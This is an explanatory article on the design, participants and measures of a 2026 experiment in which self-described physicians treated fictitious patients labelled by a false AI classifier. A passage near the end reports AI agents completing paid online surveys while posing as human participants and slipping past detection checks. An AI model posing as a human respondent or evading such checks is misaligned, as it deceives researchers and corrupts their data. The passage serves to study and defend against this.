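# How the July 2026 study of physicians and incorrect AI treatment advice was designed

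## What did the study ask, and what ideas does it rest on?

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), by Vinas, Blanco and Matute, reports two online psychology experiments on physicians who receive wrong advice from an artificial intelligence (AI) system. In both, people who said they were physicians played a doctor treating an invented disease with an invented drug. They saw 60 fictitious patients one at a time, each labeled "highly sensitive" or "lowly sensitive" to the drug. The instructions presented these labels as the output of an AI. After deciding whether to treat each patient, participants saw whether that patient recovered.

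The AI's labels were false. In Experiment 1 the drug worked moderately well, and equally well, for both groups of patients, and in Experiment 2 it worked for no one. Participants who tracked the recoveries therefore had some reason to doubt the AI. The authors wanted to know whether physicians correct a wrong AI classification when their own patients' recoveries contradict it.

Aranzazu Vinas works at the University of the Basque Country, Fernando Blanco at the University of Granada and Helena Matute at the University of Deusto, all in Spain. The journal *PLOS Digital Health* received their manuscript on 15 October 2025, accepted it on 21 May 2026 and published it on 9 July 2026. A Spanish state grant with European Union co-funding, a grant from the Basque Government and a state fellowship for Vinas funded the work. Vinas and colleagues declare no competing interests and have put their data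 and materials on the Open Science Framework, a public repository. The experiments adapt a task from *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2025), a study that used ordinary internet users and did not mention AI.

### Sorting patients, and checking the sorting

A patient classification system sorts patients into categories so that staff can decide who gets which care, and how soon. Such systems do not need AI. For example, emergency departments around the world use the Manchester Triage System, which starts from the patient's complaint. According to NEJM Clinician, the complaint leads to one of 52 pathways, and six considerations then determine the urgency: threat to life, pain, bleeding, how suddenly the problem began, level of consciousness, and temperature. *Emergency Triage*, the Manchester Triage Group's handbook,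 gives each of the five urgency categories a colour and a maximum wait: red (immediate, 0 minutes), orange (10 minutes), yellow (60 minutes), green (120 minutes) and blue (non-urgent, 240 minutes).

The invented AI sorted patients by how well they were expected to respond to a drug. In the 2025 study, Vinas and colleagues give two reasons for that choice. Doctors already consider treatment sensitivity, for instance when they personalise cancer therapy. Experience can also show that a claim about sensitivity is wrong, for example if the "lowly sensitive" patients get better on the drug as often as the others.

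AI versions of these systems make mistakes too, for example when developers train them on one population and hospitals use them on another. The usual remedy is a human supervisor, and this motivated the 2026 experiments. Vinas and colleagues cite studies in which people and AI together outperform either alone, but add that those studies mostly used AIs with low error rates. They also cite the EU's AI Act. By their summary, it forbids AI to operate autonomously in high-risk fields such as healthcare, and humans are expected to validate or reject the AI's output.

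That summary is less precise than the law. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, understand their limits, and disregard or override their outputs. Outside remote biometric identification, it does not require a human to confirm each output. These duties also do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, the day before the paper came out, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay, according to the European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act* (2025), which its research service last updated in October 2026. The date for a hospital tool depends on what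 the tool does. The European Commission's guidance on *Essential Services* puts AI that ranks emergency-department patients, without making a clinical assessment, under Annex III. Software that predicts a patient's response to a drug would more likely count as a medical device and so fall under the later date.

### Learning from cases whether a drug works

The experiments belong to a line of research much older than medical AI. Psychologists who study how people come to believe that one thing causes another often use a causal learning task. The participant goes through a series of cases. In each case a possible cause is present or absent, and then an outcome happens or fails to happen. With a drug as the cause and recovery as the outcome, every patient falls into one of four cells, which researchers conventionally letter *a* to *d*:

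| | Patient recovers | Patient does not recover |
|---|---|---|
| **Drug given** | *a* | *b* |
| **Drug withheld** | *c* | *d* |

In some versions, the experimenter decides which patients get the drug. In others, including the one Vinas and colleagues used, the participant decides, and so partly determines how many patients fall into each cell.

The standard summary of such a table is the contingency, written ΔP ("delta P"). It is the recovery rate with the drug minus the recovery rate without it:

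ΔP = *a*/(*a* + *b*) − *c*/(*c* + *d*)

Suppose a doctor gives a drug to 24 patients, of whom 18 recover, and withholds it from 16, of whom 8 recover. The recovery rates are 18/24 = 0.75 and 8/16 = 0.50, so ΔP, the difference between them, is 0.25. The 75 per cent rate alone would overstate the drug's effect, since half the untreated patients also recovered.

A randomised controlled trial makes the same comparison, as Blanco, Moreno-Fernández and Matute (2020) note in *When Success Is Not Enough*. It also assigns the drug at random, so the two groups are alike in other respects. Without that safeguard, a doctor who gives a useless drug only to the healthiest patients may see a large ΔP that the drug did not cause. The laboratory task avoids this problem because the software sets each patient's chance of recovery solely by whether the patient got the drug.

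People are reasonably good at these judgments. Their ratings of a cause generally rise and fall with ΔP, but other things also affect them. Blanco and colleagues asked 99 internet users to imagine taking a new pill for headaches. One group saw headaches on 14 of 20 days before the treatment and 8 of 20 during it, while the other group saw them go from 8 of 20 to 2 of 20. The headache rate fell by 0.30 in both cases, yet the second group rated the pill as clearly more effective. A further experiment in the same paper suggests that people were probably judging the drop in proportion to the starting rate. Going from 8 to 2 removes three-quarters of the headaches, while going from 14 to 8 removes fewer than half. Judging by proportion is a reasonable way to rate a headache pill, so a departure from ΔP is not automatically an error.

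This defence doesn't apply when ΔP is zero. A drug that has no effect has no proportional effect either, so a participant who rates it as effective is mistaken.

### Causal illusions

That mistake is called a causal illusion, the belief that one thing causes another when the two are unrelated. Researchers use it to explain, among other things, why people trust remedies that do not work. The illusion is stronger when the outcome is frequent, and stronger still when the supposed cause is frequent too.

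A second invented example shows why. It involves a disease from which 80 per cent of patients recover with or without treatment, and a drug that has no effect. One doctor gives the drug to 30 of 40 patients. On average, 24 of the treated patients recover, as do 8 of the 10 untreated. Another doctor treats only 10 of 40 patients, and on average 8 of them recover, as do 24 of the 30 untreated. ΔP is zero for both doctors. But the first has seen the drug appear to work 24 times and has only 10 untreated patients from whom to learn that people recover without it, while the second has 30.

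A perfect statistician would reach the same estimate in either position, differing only in confidence, but ordinary learners do not. Chow, Goldwater and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality*, describe a tendency to give too much weight to cell *a*, where drug and recovery coincide, and too little to recoveries without the drug. If only 20 per cent of patients recovered from the disease, the first doctor's zeal would do less harm, because the many failures would fall in cell *b*, where they are hard to miss.

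Letting participants choose whom to treat makes matters worse. They tend to give the drug to most patients, which researchers call a positive testing strategy. This is natural when the aim is to heal people, but it is a poor way to find out whether the drug works.

Physicians are taught why trials need control groups, and this might protect them from the illusion that a useless drug works. Chow and colleagues tested a brief version of such teaching with members of the public. Before a 40-patient task with a useless drug, some participants read a short explanation of why trials compare treated with untreated patients, and in a second experiment they also worked through three examples. The instruction reduced the illusion. In the versions where patients appeared one after another, it did so because participants gave the drug to fewer patients and so saw more of what happens without it. When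 recovery was frequent, however, the illusion persisted even though participants had learned the principle minutes earlier. Medical education is far more extensive than this instruction, so the result does not settle how physicians would behave.

### Trusting the machine, and testing what one already believes

The sensitivity labels introduce two more biases. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking. Article 14 of the AI Act names this bias and requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be enabled to stay aware of a possible tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much. How much checking is enough depends on the circumstances. It is not irrational for a physician who has never seen the disease or the drug, and has no reason to suspect the AI, to follow the label for the first patient. It is harder to say how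 much the physician should still trust the labels over the next 59 patients.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek out or favour evidence that fits what one already believes. In this task, it would show in which patients a participant chooses to treat. A participant who believes the label would give the drug to the "highly sensitive" patients and withhold it from many of the "lowly sensitive" ones, and so would collect plenty of evidence about the drug in the first group and little in the second. If a participant never treats a "lowly sensitive" patient, two cells are empty for that group and its ΔP cannot be computed.

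Vinas and colleagues suggest that automation bias and confirmation bias may work together. Automation bias leads the participant to accept the label, and confirmation bias leads them to give the drug often to the patients it is supposed to benefit. When those patients also recover often, the participant overestimates how well the drug works for them. Vinas and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation of what the 2025 study found in lay people.

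### What the authors expected

Earlier research supported opposite predictions about physicians. Experts in many fields learn more actively and systematically than novices and are better at ignoring irrelevant information. But other studies had found automation bias, overconfidence and confirmation bias in clinicians. The researchers gave more weight to these studies and expected physicians to behave much as the internet users had.

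For both experiments, the researchers predicted that participants would give the drug less often to patients labelled "lowly sensitive" than to those labelled "highly sensitive". They also predicted that participants, who rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100 at the end, would rate it higher for the "highly sensitive" group. They expected this because participants would see fewer recoveries among the "lowly sensitive". That follows directly in Experiment 1, where the drug works and withholding it reduces recoveries. In Experiment 2, patients recover equally often with or without the drug, so withholding it doesn't change the total number of recoveries, only how many come after a dose. The prediction then depends on participants giving too much weight to those coincidences, as people under a causal illusion do.

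Finally, Vinas and colleagues predicted that the gap between the two effectiveness judgments would be wider among participants who were favourable to AI in general, and among those who thought this AI reliable. They reasoned that if the labels work through trust in AI, people who trust AI more should show a larger effect.

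## What did the physicians see and do, patient by patient?

Each participant read instructions, made 60 treatment decisions and then answered a few rating questions. Vinas and colleagues added physicians and an AI to the design of their 2025 study, and they seem to have removed its drug budget. That budget was ample for some participants and tight for others, and a bar on the screen shrank with every dose. The 2026 article mentions no budget.

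### What the participants read first

Participants had to imagine that they were doctors treating a rare disease. They read that the treatment was still being developed and had not yet been proven effective. Vinas and colleagues invented both the disease and the drug because physicians might have had experience with real ones. Participants also read in the instructions that the AI's "highly sensitive" label meant a patient was more likely to improve with the treatment.

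A "lowly sensitive" patient could still benefit from the drug, though less than a more sensitive one, and the article mentions no price, shortage or side effect that might have made a physician hesitate to use it. A physician who believed every label could therefore still have treated all 60 patients.

Whether treating everyone was a good idea depends on what the participants were trying to achieve. Vinas and colleagues do not report in the paper whether they set a goal, so it is unclear whether the physicians were supposed to heal as many patients as possible, find out whether the drug worked, or both. They refer readers to the Open Science Framework for the full instructions.

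Earlier versions of the task did give participants a goal, which varied between studies. In the 2025 study, Vinas and colleagues asked participants to heal as many patients as possible and to manage the budget efficiently. They thought that omitting the request to heal would change little, because most people would pursue healing anyway, but added that stressing it typically strengthens causal illusions. Yarritu and Matute (2015), in *Previous knowledge can induce an illusion of causality through actively biasing behavior*, used nearly the same story, including a rare "Lindsay Syndrome", but asked participants to learn how effective the medicine was.

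Instructions of this kind can change the result. Yarritu and Matute describe an earlier experiment by Matute in which people who wanted to produce an outcome acted very often and came to believe they controlled it. When Matute told participants to act less often, they did so and correctly detected that they had no control.

The two goals would call for different behaviour from the physicians. In Experiment 1, where the drug works, a doctor who only wants to heal people should give it to everyone once it seems to help, while a doctor who wants to measure its effect should leave a fair number of patients untreated in both groups. Treating half of the "lowly sensitive" patients is therefore poor medicine but reasonable research, and a reader who doesn't know the physician's goal can't tell from that choice alone whether it was a mistake.

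### Sixty decisions

Participants saw the 60 patients in random order, 30 with each sensitivity label. Before each decision, they learned only that the patient had Lyndsay syndrome and which label the AI had given. They saw the result immediately after deciding. The 2025 version used two screens per patient, one with buttons for the decision and one with the result.

Here is how four patients might go in Experiment 1. These patients, and the physician who treats them, are invented.

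The first patient is "highly sensitive". The physician gives the drug, and the patient heals. The second is "lowly sensitive". The physician doubts that the drug would do much and withholds it, and the patient does not heal. The third is also "lowly sensitive", but the physician tries the drug anyway, and the patient heals. The fourth is "highly sensitive", gets the drug, and does not heal.

The second patient provides no evidence for the AI's label, because a person who never received the drug cannot show how well it would have worked. The physician has learned only that one untreated patient stayed ill, which is information about the disease. The third and fourth patients count only slightly against the AI, because the labels were supposed to express probabilities. Even a correct AI would sometimes call a patient "highly sensitive" who then fails to recover.

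So no single patient could show that the labels were false. The physician had to compare groups, which meant keeping track of eight numbers (the four cells *a* to *d* for each of the two labels). The patients appeared one by one, in mixed order, and the published procedure includes no running tally or final summary table. Physicians reading a clinical trial would find these numbers already counted, but here they had to remember them, or at least form an impression of them, while making decisions.

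Those decisions in turn affected the numbers, and Yarritu and Matute show how an expectation can bias judgments in this way. Some of their participants read that 8 of 10 earlier patients had recovered after taking the medicine, and others read that 8 of 10 had recovered without it. In the task itself, 80 per cent of patients recovered whether or not they took the medicine. When participants chose whom to treat, the expectation affected their judgments by changing how often they gave the medicine. When the experimenters chose, only the frequency of treatment affected participants' judgments.

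In the 2026 experiments, the label created the expectation, and the physicians were free to act on it. But a label may also affect people's ratings of a treatment without changing whom they treat. In the first of the 2025 experiments, participants with an ample budget gave the effective drug about equally often to both groups, yet still rated it as less effective for the supposedly less sensitive group. Some of them probably based their ratings directly on the label.

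In Experiment 1, after the final effectiveness ratings, the physicians also answered questions about the reliability of this AI and about AI in general.

### The recovery rates

The software used the same recovery rates for both labels:

| | Recover with the drug | Recover without the drug | ΔP |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1, "highly sensitive"** | 70% | 20% | 0.50 |
| **Experiment 1, "lowly sensitive"** | 70% | 20% | 0.50 |
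| **Experiment 2, "highly sensitive"** | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| **Experiment 2, "lowly sensitive"** | 70% | 70% | 0 |

In Experiment 1, five more patients in every ten recovered with the drug than without it. Calling a patient "highly sensitive" to it was therefore defensible, but the distinction was wrong because the "lowly sensitive" patients benefited just as much. For the labels to be right, the drug would have had to raise the recovery rate more among the "highly sensitive" patients, for example from 20 to 70 per cent, compared with 20 to 40 per cent among the others. In Experiment 2, nobody was sensitive to the drug. The labels carried no information about the patients in either experiment, so they failed more completely than a real classifier that is right about most patients.

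The recovery rate a participant sees can differ from the programmed rate. Suppose a physician in Experiment 1 leaves ten "lowly sensitive" patients untreated. On average, two of them recover. But if the software decided each case by an independent draw, about one such physician in nine would see no recoveries, and about one in eight would see four or more. An unbiased physician might then reach a wrong conclusion from an unlucky sample. In the 2025 study, Vinas and colleagues guarded against this by programming the task to keep the totals close to the intended rates. They also checked the contingencies participants actually encountered and found them close to the programmed ones. The 2026 article reports no such check, although it uses an adaptation of the same task.

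The drug in Experiment 2 was useless because patients recovered at the same rate, 70 per cent, with or without it. A rate of 20 per cent in both cases would also have made it useless, but Vinas and colleagues chose 70 because causal illusions are stronger when recovery is frequent.

Treated patients recover at a rate of 70 per cent in both experiments, so a physician who gave the drug to all 60 patients would see about 42 recoveries in either one. A physician who treated nobody would see about 12 recoveries in Experiment 1 and about 42 in Experiment 2. Participants could therefore discover that the second drug was useless only by leaving some patients untreated and noticing that they recovered anyway.

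Experiment 2 is therefore a deliberately hard test. This is legitimate, and many real illnesses also pass without treatment, which is when useless remedies often seem to work. But we can't assume that any illusion found in Experiment 2 would be as large for diseases from which few people recover without treatment.

### One comparison within people, another between experiments

The sensitivity label divided each physician's patients into two groups of 30, so the study can compare how the same physician treated and judged both groups. Psychologists call this a within-subject design. It largely cancels out differences between people, since a physician who is generally cautious about new drugs is cautious with both groups. The fictitious patients differed only in the label and the chance course of their illness, so a consistent difference in how physicians treated the two groups must come from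 the label.

The drawback is that the contrast is hard to miss. A physician who sees "highly sensitive" and "lowly sensitive" alternate for 60 patients, with no other information on the screen, may well infer that the researchers expect the two groups to get different treatment. Seeing only one of the labels would not give a physician that hint.

Whether the drug worked, by contrast, depended on the experiment, and the researchers did not randomly assign physicians to experiments. They ran Experiment 1 with the working drug, then recruited other physicians for Experiment 2 with the useless one. The two groups may therefore have differed in other ways, such as experience or caution. If physicians in Experiment 2 gave the drug less often, its uselessness is a likely reason but not the only possible one. The extra questions about AI in Experiment 1 are not a plausible cause, because participants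 answered them after they had finished treating and rating.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledged this limitation in their 2025 study, which had the same structure. They wrote that they could not say how effectiveness interacts with the other factors because they had not tested effective and ineffective treatments within one experiment. This limitation does not affect the conclusions within each experiment.

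### What the physicians did not know

The physicians saw no information about their patients' medical history, other illnesses or how the disease had developed. Vinas and colleagues left this out so that the label, the treatment and the outcome would be the only information available. This kept physicians from using outside knowledge and let the researchers attribute differences in treatment to the label. The researchers concede that the setup is artificial, because clinicians normally draw on several sources of information and have more than two options.

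In a hospital, a physician who distrusts an AI's classification can examine the patient, order a test or read the notes. Physicians in the experiment could do none of these things. All 60 patients looked identical on the screen apart from the label, so physicians had no grounds for thinking that the AI was wrong about any one of them. They could correct for its errors only by noticing, over many patients, that the labels made no difference.

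A common safeguard is to ask users to commit to their own opinion before they see the AI's. That would have made little sense here, because the physicians would have had nothing to base an opinion on. Vinas and colleagues showed the label first, which they describe as the most common arrangement in practice.

The participants knew even less about the AI. They did not learn how it worked, what data it used or whether anyone had validated it. Vinas and colleagues withheld these details because the way researchers present an AI can affect how much people trust it. The researchers think participants probably still assumed the system was validated and free of errors.

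A careful physician might have questioned the instructions, which described the drug as unproven and still under development but presented the AI as already able to predict who would respond to it. An AI would normally need data from treated patients to learn this, and if enough data existed, someone should have had at least some idea of whether the drug worked. Vinas and colleagues do not discuss this tension or report whether any participant remarked on it.

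### How public accounts have misdescribed the task

No AI system took part in either experiment. The labels were part of the task, and Vinas and colleagues call the AI fictitious in their discussion. Their abstract is less clear. It describes physicians who "interacted with an Artificial Intelligence system", so someone who reads only the abstract could easily think a real program had made the errors.

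The AI's labels also only predicted who would benefit from the medication, and the physicians decided what to do with that prediction. DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026), an article in a digital health publication, wrongly describes the AI as "recommending more doses of medication" for the highly sensitive patients. Here too the paper's wording invites the confusion, since it often refers to the AI's "recommendation". The difference matters for judging the physicians. A doctor who treats two patients has disobeyed an AI that ordered treatment for only one of them, but could treat both while fully accepting these labels.

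The same article makes a second error, about what the doctors saw in Experiment 2. About 70 per cent of patients healed, which made the useless drug look good. The evidence against the drug was that patients healed just as often without it. But according to DHInsights, the doctors failed to notice that the treatment was useless even when they saw evidence that their patients had not healed. A few lines earlier, the article quotes the lead author explaining that the healing rate was the same with and without the drug.

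*Physicians Over-Trust Faulty AI Recommendations in Clinical Decision-Making* wrongly classifies the study as an "AI incident" with physical injury as the type of harm. It is an entry in the AI incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. Under the entry's own definition, the use of an AI system must have led directly or indirectly to harm to people, but the study's patients and AI were fictitious, and nobody took the drug. The entry's stated reason for the classification is that physicians' reliance on a faulty AI system indirectly led to potential harm to patients, which made this more than a hypothetical hazard. The OECD marks both the summary and the reasoning as AI-generated, and a notice on the page warns against reporting the monitor's information as the official view of the organisation or its member countries.

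## Who were the participants, and how sure is it that they were physicians?

Vinas and colleagues recruited all their participants through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in research. They admitted only people who spoke fluent English, had not taken part in the group's earlier experiments and worked as doctors in the healthcare sector. They had never used Prolific's professional filter before, so they also asked participants "Do you work in the healthcare sector?" and "Do you work as a doctor?" They planned to exclude anyone who answered no to either question, but nobody did.

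The University of Deusto's Ethical Review Board approved both experiments, and all participants gave informed consent. The researchers collected no personal or identifiable data. This protected the participants, but it also meant that nobody could look them up in a medical register, so the evidence that they were physicians is their own report.

### From 241 recruits to 223 participants

Every excluded participant had failed an attention check, a question meant to catch people who are not reading carefully. The researchers had decided in advance to exclude anyone who failed one. Both experiments had a check at the end of the instructions, and Experiment 1 had another in the questionnaire about attitudes to AI, which participants filled in last.

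| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Recruited** | 120 | 121 |
| **Failed the check after the instructions** | 6 | 3 |
| **Failed the check in the questionnaire** | 9 | (no questionnaire) |
| **Left for analysis** | 105 | 118 |
| **Mean age** | 38.6 | 36.6 |
| **Mean years of professional experience** | 13.1 | 10.6 |
| **Commonest specialties** | General Medicine (28), Pediatrics (9) | General Medicine (34), Internal Medicine (13) |

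The target for Experiment 2 was also 120 participants, and one more got in because of technical errors. People who had done Experiment 1 could not enter Experiment 2, so the 223 participants should all be different people.

Experiment 2 screened participants less strictly, with no second check. In Experiment 1, nine of the 114 people who passed the first check (about 8 per cent) failed the second. If people in Experiment 2 were equally inattentive, about nine of the 118 would have failed a second check, and their answers would still be in the data.

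One analysis in Experiment 1, of how reliable participants thought the AI was, seems to include fewer than 105 people. Its printed degrees of freedom (a number that depends on sample size) imply 99. Vinas and colleagues do not explain the difference.

The gender counts contain a clearer mistake. The article reports 58 women and 47 men for Experiment 1, which adds up to 105. It gives the same two numbers for Experiment 2, which had 118 participants. The exact match looks much more like a copying error than the result of 13 people giving another answer or none. The publisher's PDF has the same figures. None of the reported analyses uses gender, so the error does not affect the results.

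The participants' ages and years of experience are plausible for physicians. Subtracting mean experience from mean age gives a starting age of about 25.5 in Experiment 1 and 26 in Experiment 2, roughly when many doctors begin to practise. This is weak evidence, because someone inventing a medical career could choose believable numbers. Both samples mixed beginners with veterans, with a standard deviation of experience of 11.3 years in Experiment 1 and 9.4 years in Experiment 2.

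Participants typed their specialty into a text box, and the researchers sorted the answers using a World Health Organization classification. They sorted 62 of the 223 participants into General Medicine. Vinas and colleagues suggest that doctors in such specialties learn to work within established protocols, while doctors with strong research training might be more willing to test a classification against their own patients. They could not check this because they did not measure research training.

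The article omits which countries the participants worked in, when they took part and how much they were paid. Pay matters because it affects who volunteers and how hard they try. In the first experiment of the 2025 study, Vinas and colleagues paid ordinary internet users £1 for about ten minutes, or £6 an hour, which is the minimum for all studies given in Prolific's *Methodological Justification Pack*. A similar rate would attract few well-paid consultants, and those who accepted it might not concentrate hard on 60 imaginary patients. Prolific's template for describing a study's methods includes a space for the rate of pay.

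### Was the sample large enough?

Vinas and colleagues chose the sample size for "economic reasons" and then ran a sensitivity analysis, which calculates the smallest effect a study with that many participants would be likely to detect. "Likely" usually means 80 per cent power, so if an effect of that size exists, four out of five such studies would find a statistically significant result. Researchers often instead start from the effect they expect and calculate how many participants they need to detect it.

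The article gives *f* = 0.129 as the smallest effect detectable with 120 participants. *f* compares the spread between the conditions' averages with the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.10 is small and 0.25 is medium.

The article says that this figure applies to "the 2x2 interaction". A 2x2 interaction involves two factors with two levels each, where the effect of one factor depends on the level of the other. But each of the 2026 experiments has only one such factor, the sensitivity label. The 2025 study had a second factor, the drug budget, and its article contains an almost identical sentence with 100 participants and *f* = 0.14. One possible explanation is that the authors reused the wording and updated the numbers.

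The number may well be right. A standard calculation for 120 people who each judge both labels also gives *f* of about 0.129, if each person's two scores correlate at 0.5, a common default assumption. This corresponds to an average difference between the labels of about 0.26 times the standard deviation of the participants' individual differences between the two labels. After the exclusions, the smallest detectable difference is still about 0.26 standard deviations in Experiment 2 and rises to about 0.28 in Experiment 1. Both experiments were therefore large enough to detect a fairly small effect of the label.

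The sample of 105 people was less suited to testing whether people who trust AI more are also more influenced by its labels. That test depends on differences between participants, and a sample of this size gives 80 per cent power only for correlations of about 0.27 or more. The study could easily have missed a weaker relationship.

### What Prolific checks, and what it takes on trust

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that relying on self-reported profession is a limitation. They argue that profession, specialty and years of experience are objective facts, which people are unlikely to misremember or deceive themselves about. They also note that they asked participants about their profession again, in addition to Prolific's questionnaire.

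The two added questions could catch people who had changed jobs or filled in their profile wrongly. Prolific recommends repeating screening questions because participants' answers may change. But the main worry is lying, and someone who has falsely told Prolific that they are a doctor will say so again when a study asks, especially when the question makes the desired answer obvious.

"Doctor" is also slightly ambiguous, since a clinical psychologist or a pharmacist with a doctorate could truthfully answer yes to both questions. The specialty question might have revealed such cases, but the article lists only the two most common specialties in each experiment and doesn't give the specialties of the other 139 of the 223 participants.

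Prolific checks that its participants are real people. According to its March 2026 guidance, they must show a government-issued identity document and record a live video selfie before entering any study, and they face surprise re-checks later. But an identity document doesn't normally show whether its holder practises medicine. According to the same guidance, Prolific collects demographic information through self-report questionnaires and re-verifies it periodically. *Are You a Real Software Engineer?* (2024), a paper on recruiting programmers, notes that the platform does not verify or assess the skills people report.

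Prolific also offers participants whose qualifications it has checked. Prolific's *Domain Experts* describes a separate, more expensive pool that includes licensed healthcare professionals such as general practitioners. Prolific's *Specialist clinical judgment for healthcare AI evaluation* advertises clinicians whom the company checks against official registers, including the UK General Medical Council's. These services may not have been available when Vinas and colleagues recruited. Their article mentions neither service, and its reference to a questionnaire suggests that they used the ordinary filter. They could not easily have checked registers themselves, because Prolific's *Participant vetting and identifiers* forbids researchers to ask for names without the company's approval.

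### How often do people lie to get into a paid study?

Most of the direct evidence comes from other settings. In four studies on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, Chandler and Paolacci's *Lie for a Dime* (2016) found that a substantial number of people misrepresented themselves when a study stated whom it wanted, or when they could infer this from an earlier rejection or from similar studies. BioEdge's *When research participation pays, some people lie* reports a University of Pennsylvania study in which up to 23 per cent of respondents lied about their eligibility for a survey when offered money. Even small payments had this effect.

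The problem is worst for rare groups. Suppose a panel has 10,000 members, of whom 100 are physicians, and only 2 per cent of the other 9,900 falsely claim to be physicians. Those 198 people would make up about two-thirds of the panel's self-described physicians.

It would be wrong to apply that fraction to the 2026 study, because Prolific's members fill in their profiles before they know which studies will use them and so have less reason to claim a particular profession. They also risk losing their accounts if caught lying. But *Software Engineering User Study Recruitment on Prolific* (Reid, Wagner and colleagues, 2022) warns that participants may give false information to get into more studies. Nobody has published an estimate of how many of Prolific's self-described doctors are impostors, and the 2026 article doesn't provide a way to make one. Many of the 223 were probably physicians,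 but how many is unknown.

Lay people posing as physicians would matter most for the claim that physicians behave like everyone else. The 2025 study had already found that lay people follow false labels, so these impostors would make the physician sample look more like the general public. If real physicians are better at noticing false labels, impostors would hide part of that advantage. But if medical training makes people more deferential to classification systems, as Vinas and colleagues suggest it might, impostors would make the label's effect look smaller than it is among real physicians.

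### Could some of the participants have been AI?

A newer worry is that AI programs take surveys for money. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI agents, each of which completed the same survey 40 times. The cheapest ran on the researchers' own computer and cost only the electricity, while the most expensive cost $1.81 per survey. Every agent failed at least one detection check, but no single check reliably caught them all. Written answers distinguished agents from humans far better than timing or ratings did.

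Estimates of how often AI agents answer online surveys vary widely. Chen, Urminsky and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, found that between 6 and 41 per cent of respondents on seven platforms failed AI tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4 per cent of people tested in person. *AI agent debate*, an open letter by Prolific's chief executive, Bradley, cites a company study of 5,200 participants on ten platforms, in which detected agents made up 1 per cent or less of participants everywhere except Mechanical Turk. Prolific has a commercial interest in that result, and Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* identifies the study's lead author as a Prolific employee.

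Real people can also ask a chatbot for help. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a study on Prolific, run without protection against bots, in which 45 per cent of participants showed signs of possible AI use in their written answers. Prolific's own figures are far lower, though they differ between documents. In one, an audit in January 2026 flagged 0.8 per cent of responses for AI-generated content. In another, the figure from an audit that month is less than 0.1 per cent of participants.

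The physicians' task gave people little reason to use a chatbot, because it consisted almost entirely of clicking. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a review, reports the heaviest AI use, close to one-third, in tasks that involve a lot of text. But with so little writing, researchers also had little chance of spotting AI use. Prolific's *Authenticity checks* dates the company's first test for AI-written answers to May 2025, five months before the journal received the manuscript. Vinas and colleagues do not report using the test, which would have had little text to check.

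It is hard to say how AI participants would have changed the results. A capable agent that tallied the recoveries could have discovered that the labels were false, which would make physicians look better than they are. An agent that believed the instructions would have followed the labels and made physicians look worse.

Careless people are probably a bigger problem than bots. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes recent papers that attribute most poor-quality responses to people. Prolific does comparatively well. Kay (2025) gave people on three platforms pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". On Prolific, responses to most pairs correlated negatively, as they should if people read the statements. On Mechanical Turk, responses to over 96 per cent of pairs correlated positively.

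Carelessness can shrink or enlarge the apparent effect of the label. Participants who click at random shrink it, because on average they treat and rate both groups alike. Participants who save effort by giving the drug whenever the screen shows "highly sensitive" enlarge it. In Experiment 2, random clicking would also make the useless drug look better, because the correct rating was zero and any error had to be upward. This effect would be modest. If a tenth of the participants chose ratings at random, averaging 50, and everyone else correctly answered zero, the average rating would be 5 out of 100.

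## What was measured, and what counted as a correct answer?

For each sensitivity label, Vinas and colleagues measured how often each physician gave the drug and how well the physician thought it worked.

The treatment rate, written P(C) in the article, is the number of doses a physician gave to patients with one label, divided by 30. A physician who treated 27 of the "highly sensitive" patients and 18 of the "lowly sensitive" ones would have treatment rates of 27/30 = 0.90 and 18/30 = 0.60, a difference of 0.30 between the two labels.

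The effectiveness judgment is a rating from 0 ("completely ineffective") through 50 ("moderately effective") to 100 ("completely effective"). Physicians gave one rating for each label after seeing all 60 patients. Both questions appeared on the same screen in random order. If a physician answered 70 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 45 for the others, the label made a 25-point difference to that physician's belief.

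### Why measure behaviour and belief separately?

Physicians' treatment decisions don't reliably show whether they believed the labels. A physician could have believed every label and still treated everyone, or doubted the labels and left some patients untreated as a comparison.

Behaviour also affects belief, because it determines what evidence a participant sees. In *Thinking fast and biased* (2026), Blanco, Moreno-Fernández and Matute gave 200 internet users a similar task with 30 patients and a useless drug. Eighty per cent of patients recovered whether or not they took it. The more often participants gave the drug, the more effective they tended to rate it (rank correlation 0.63), and 87 of the 200 gave it to every patient. Those 87 never saw an untreated patient, so ΔP could not be computed for them.

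In their second experiment, the researchers decided who got the drug. All 200 participants saw 20 treated and 20 untreated patients, with 16 recoveries in each group. The average rating was 51, compared with 66 when participants had chosen for themselves. The two experiments used different people and slightly different numbers of patients, so the 15-point drop is only a rough guide to how much choosing affected the ratings. But people clearly overrated the drug even when they all saw the same balanced evidence.

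Neither of the physicians' measures shows change over time. A physician who withheld the drug from the first 15 "lowly sensitive" patients and gave it to the last 15 has a treatment rate of 0.50, and so does one who alternated throughout. The first may have discovered that the label was wrong, but the article reports only totals, which don't distinguish the two.

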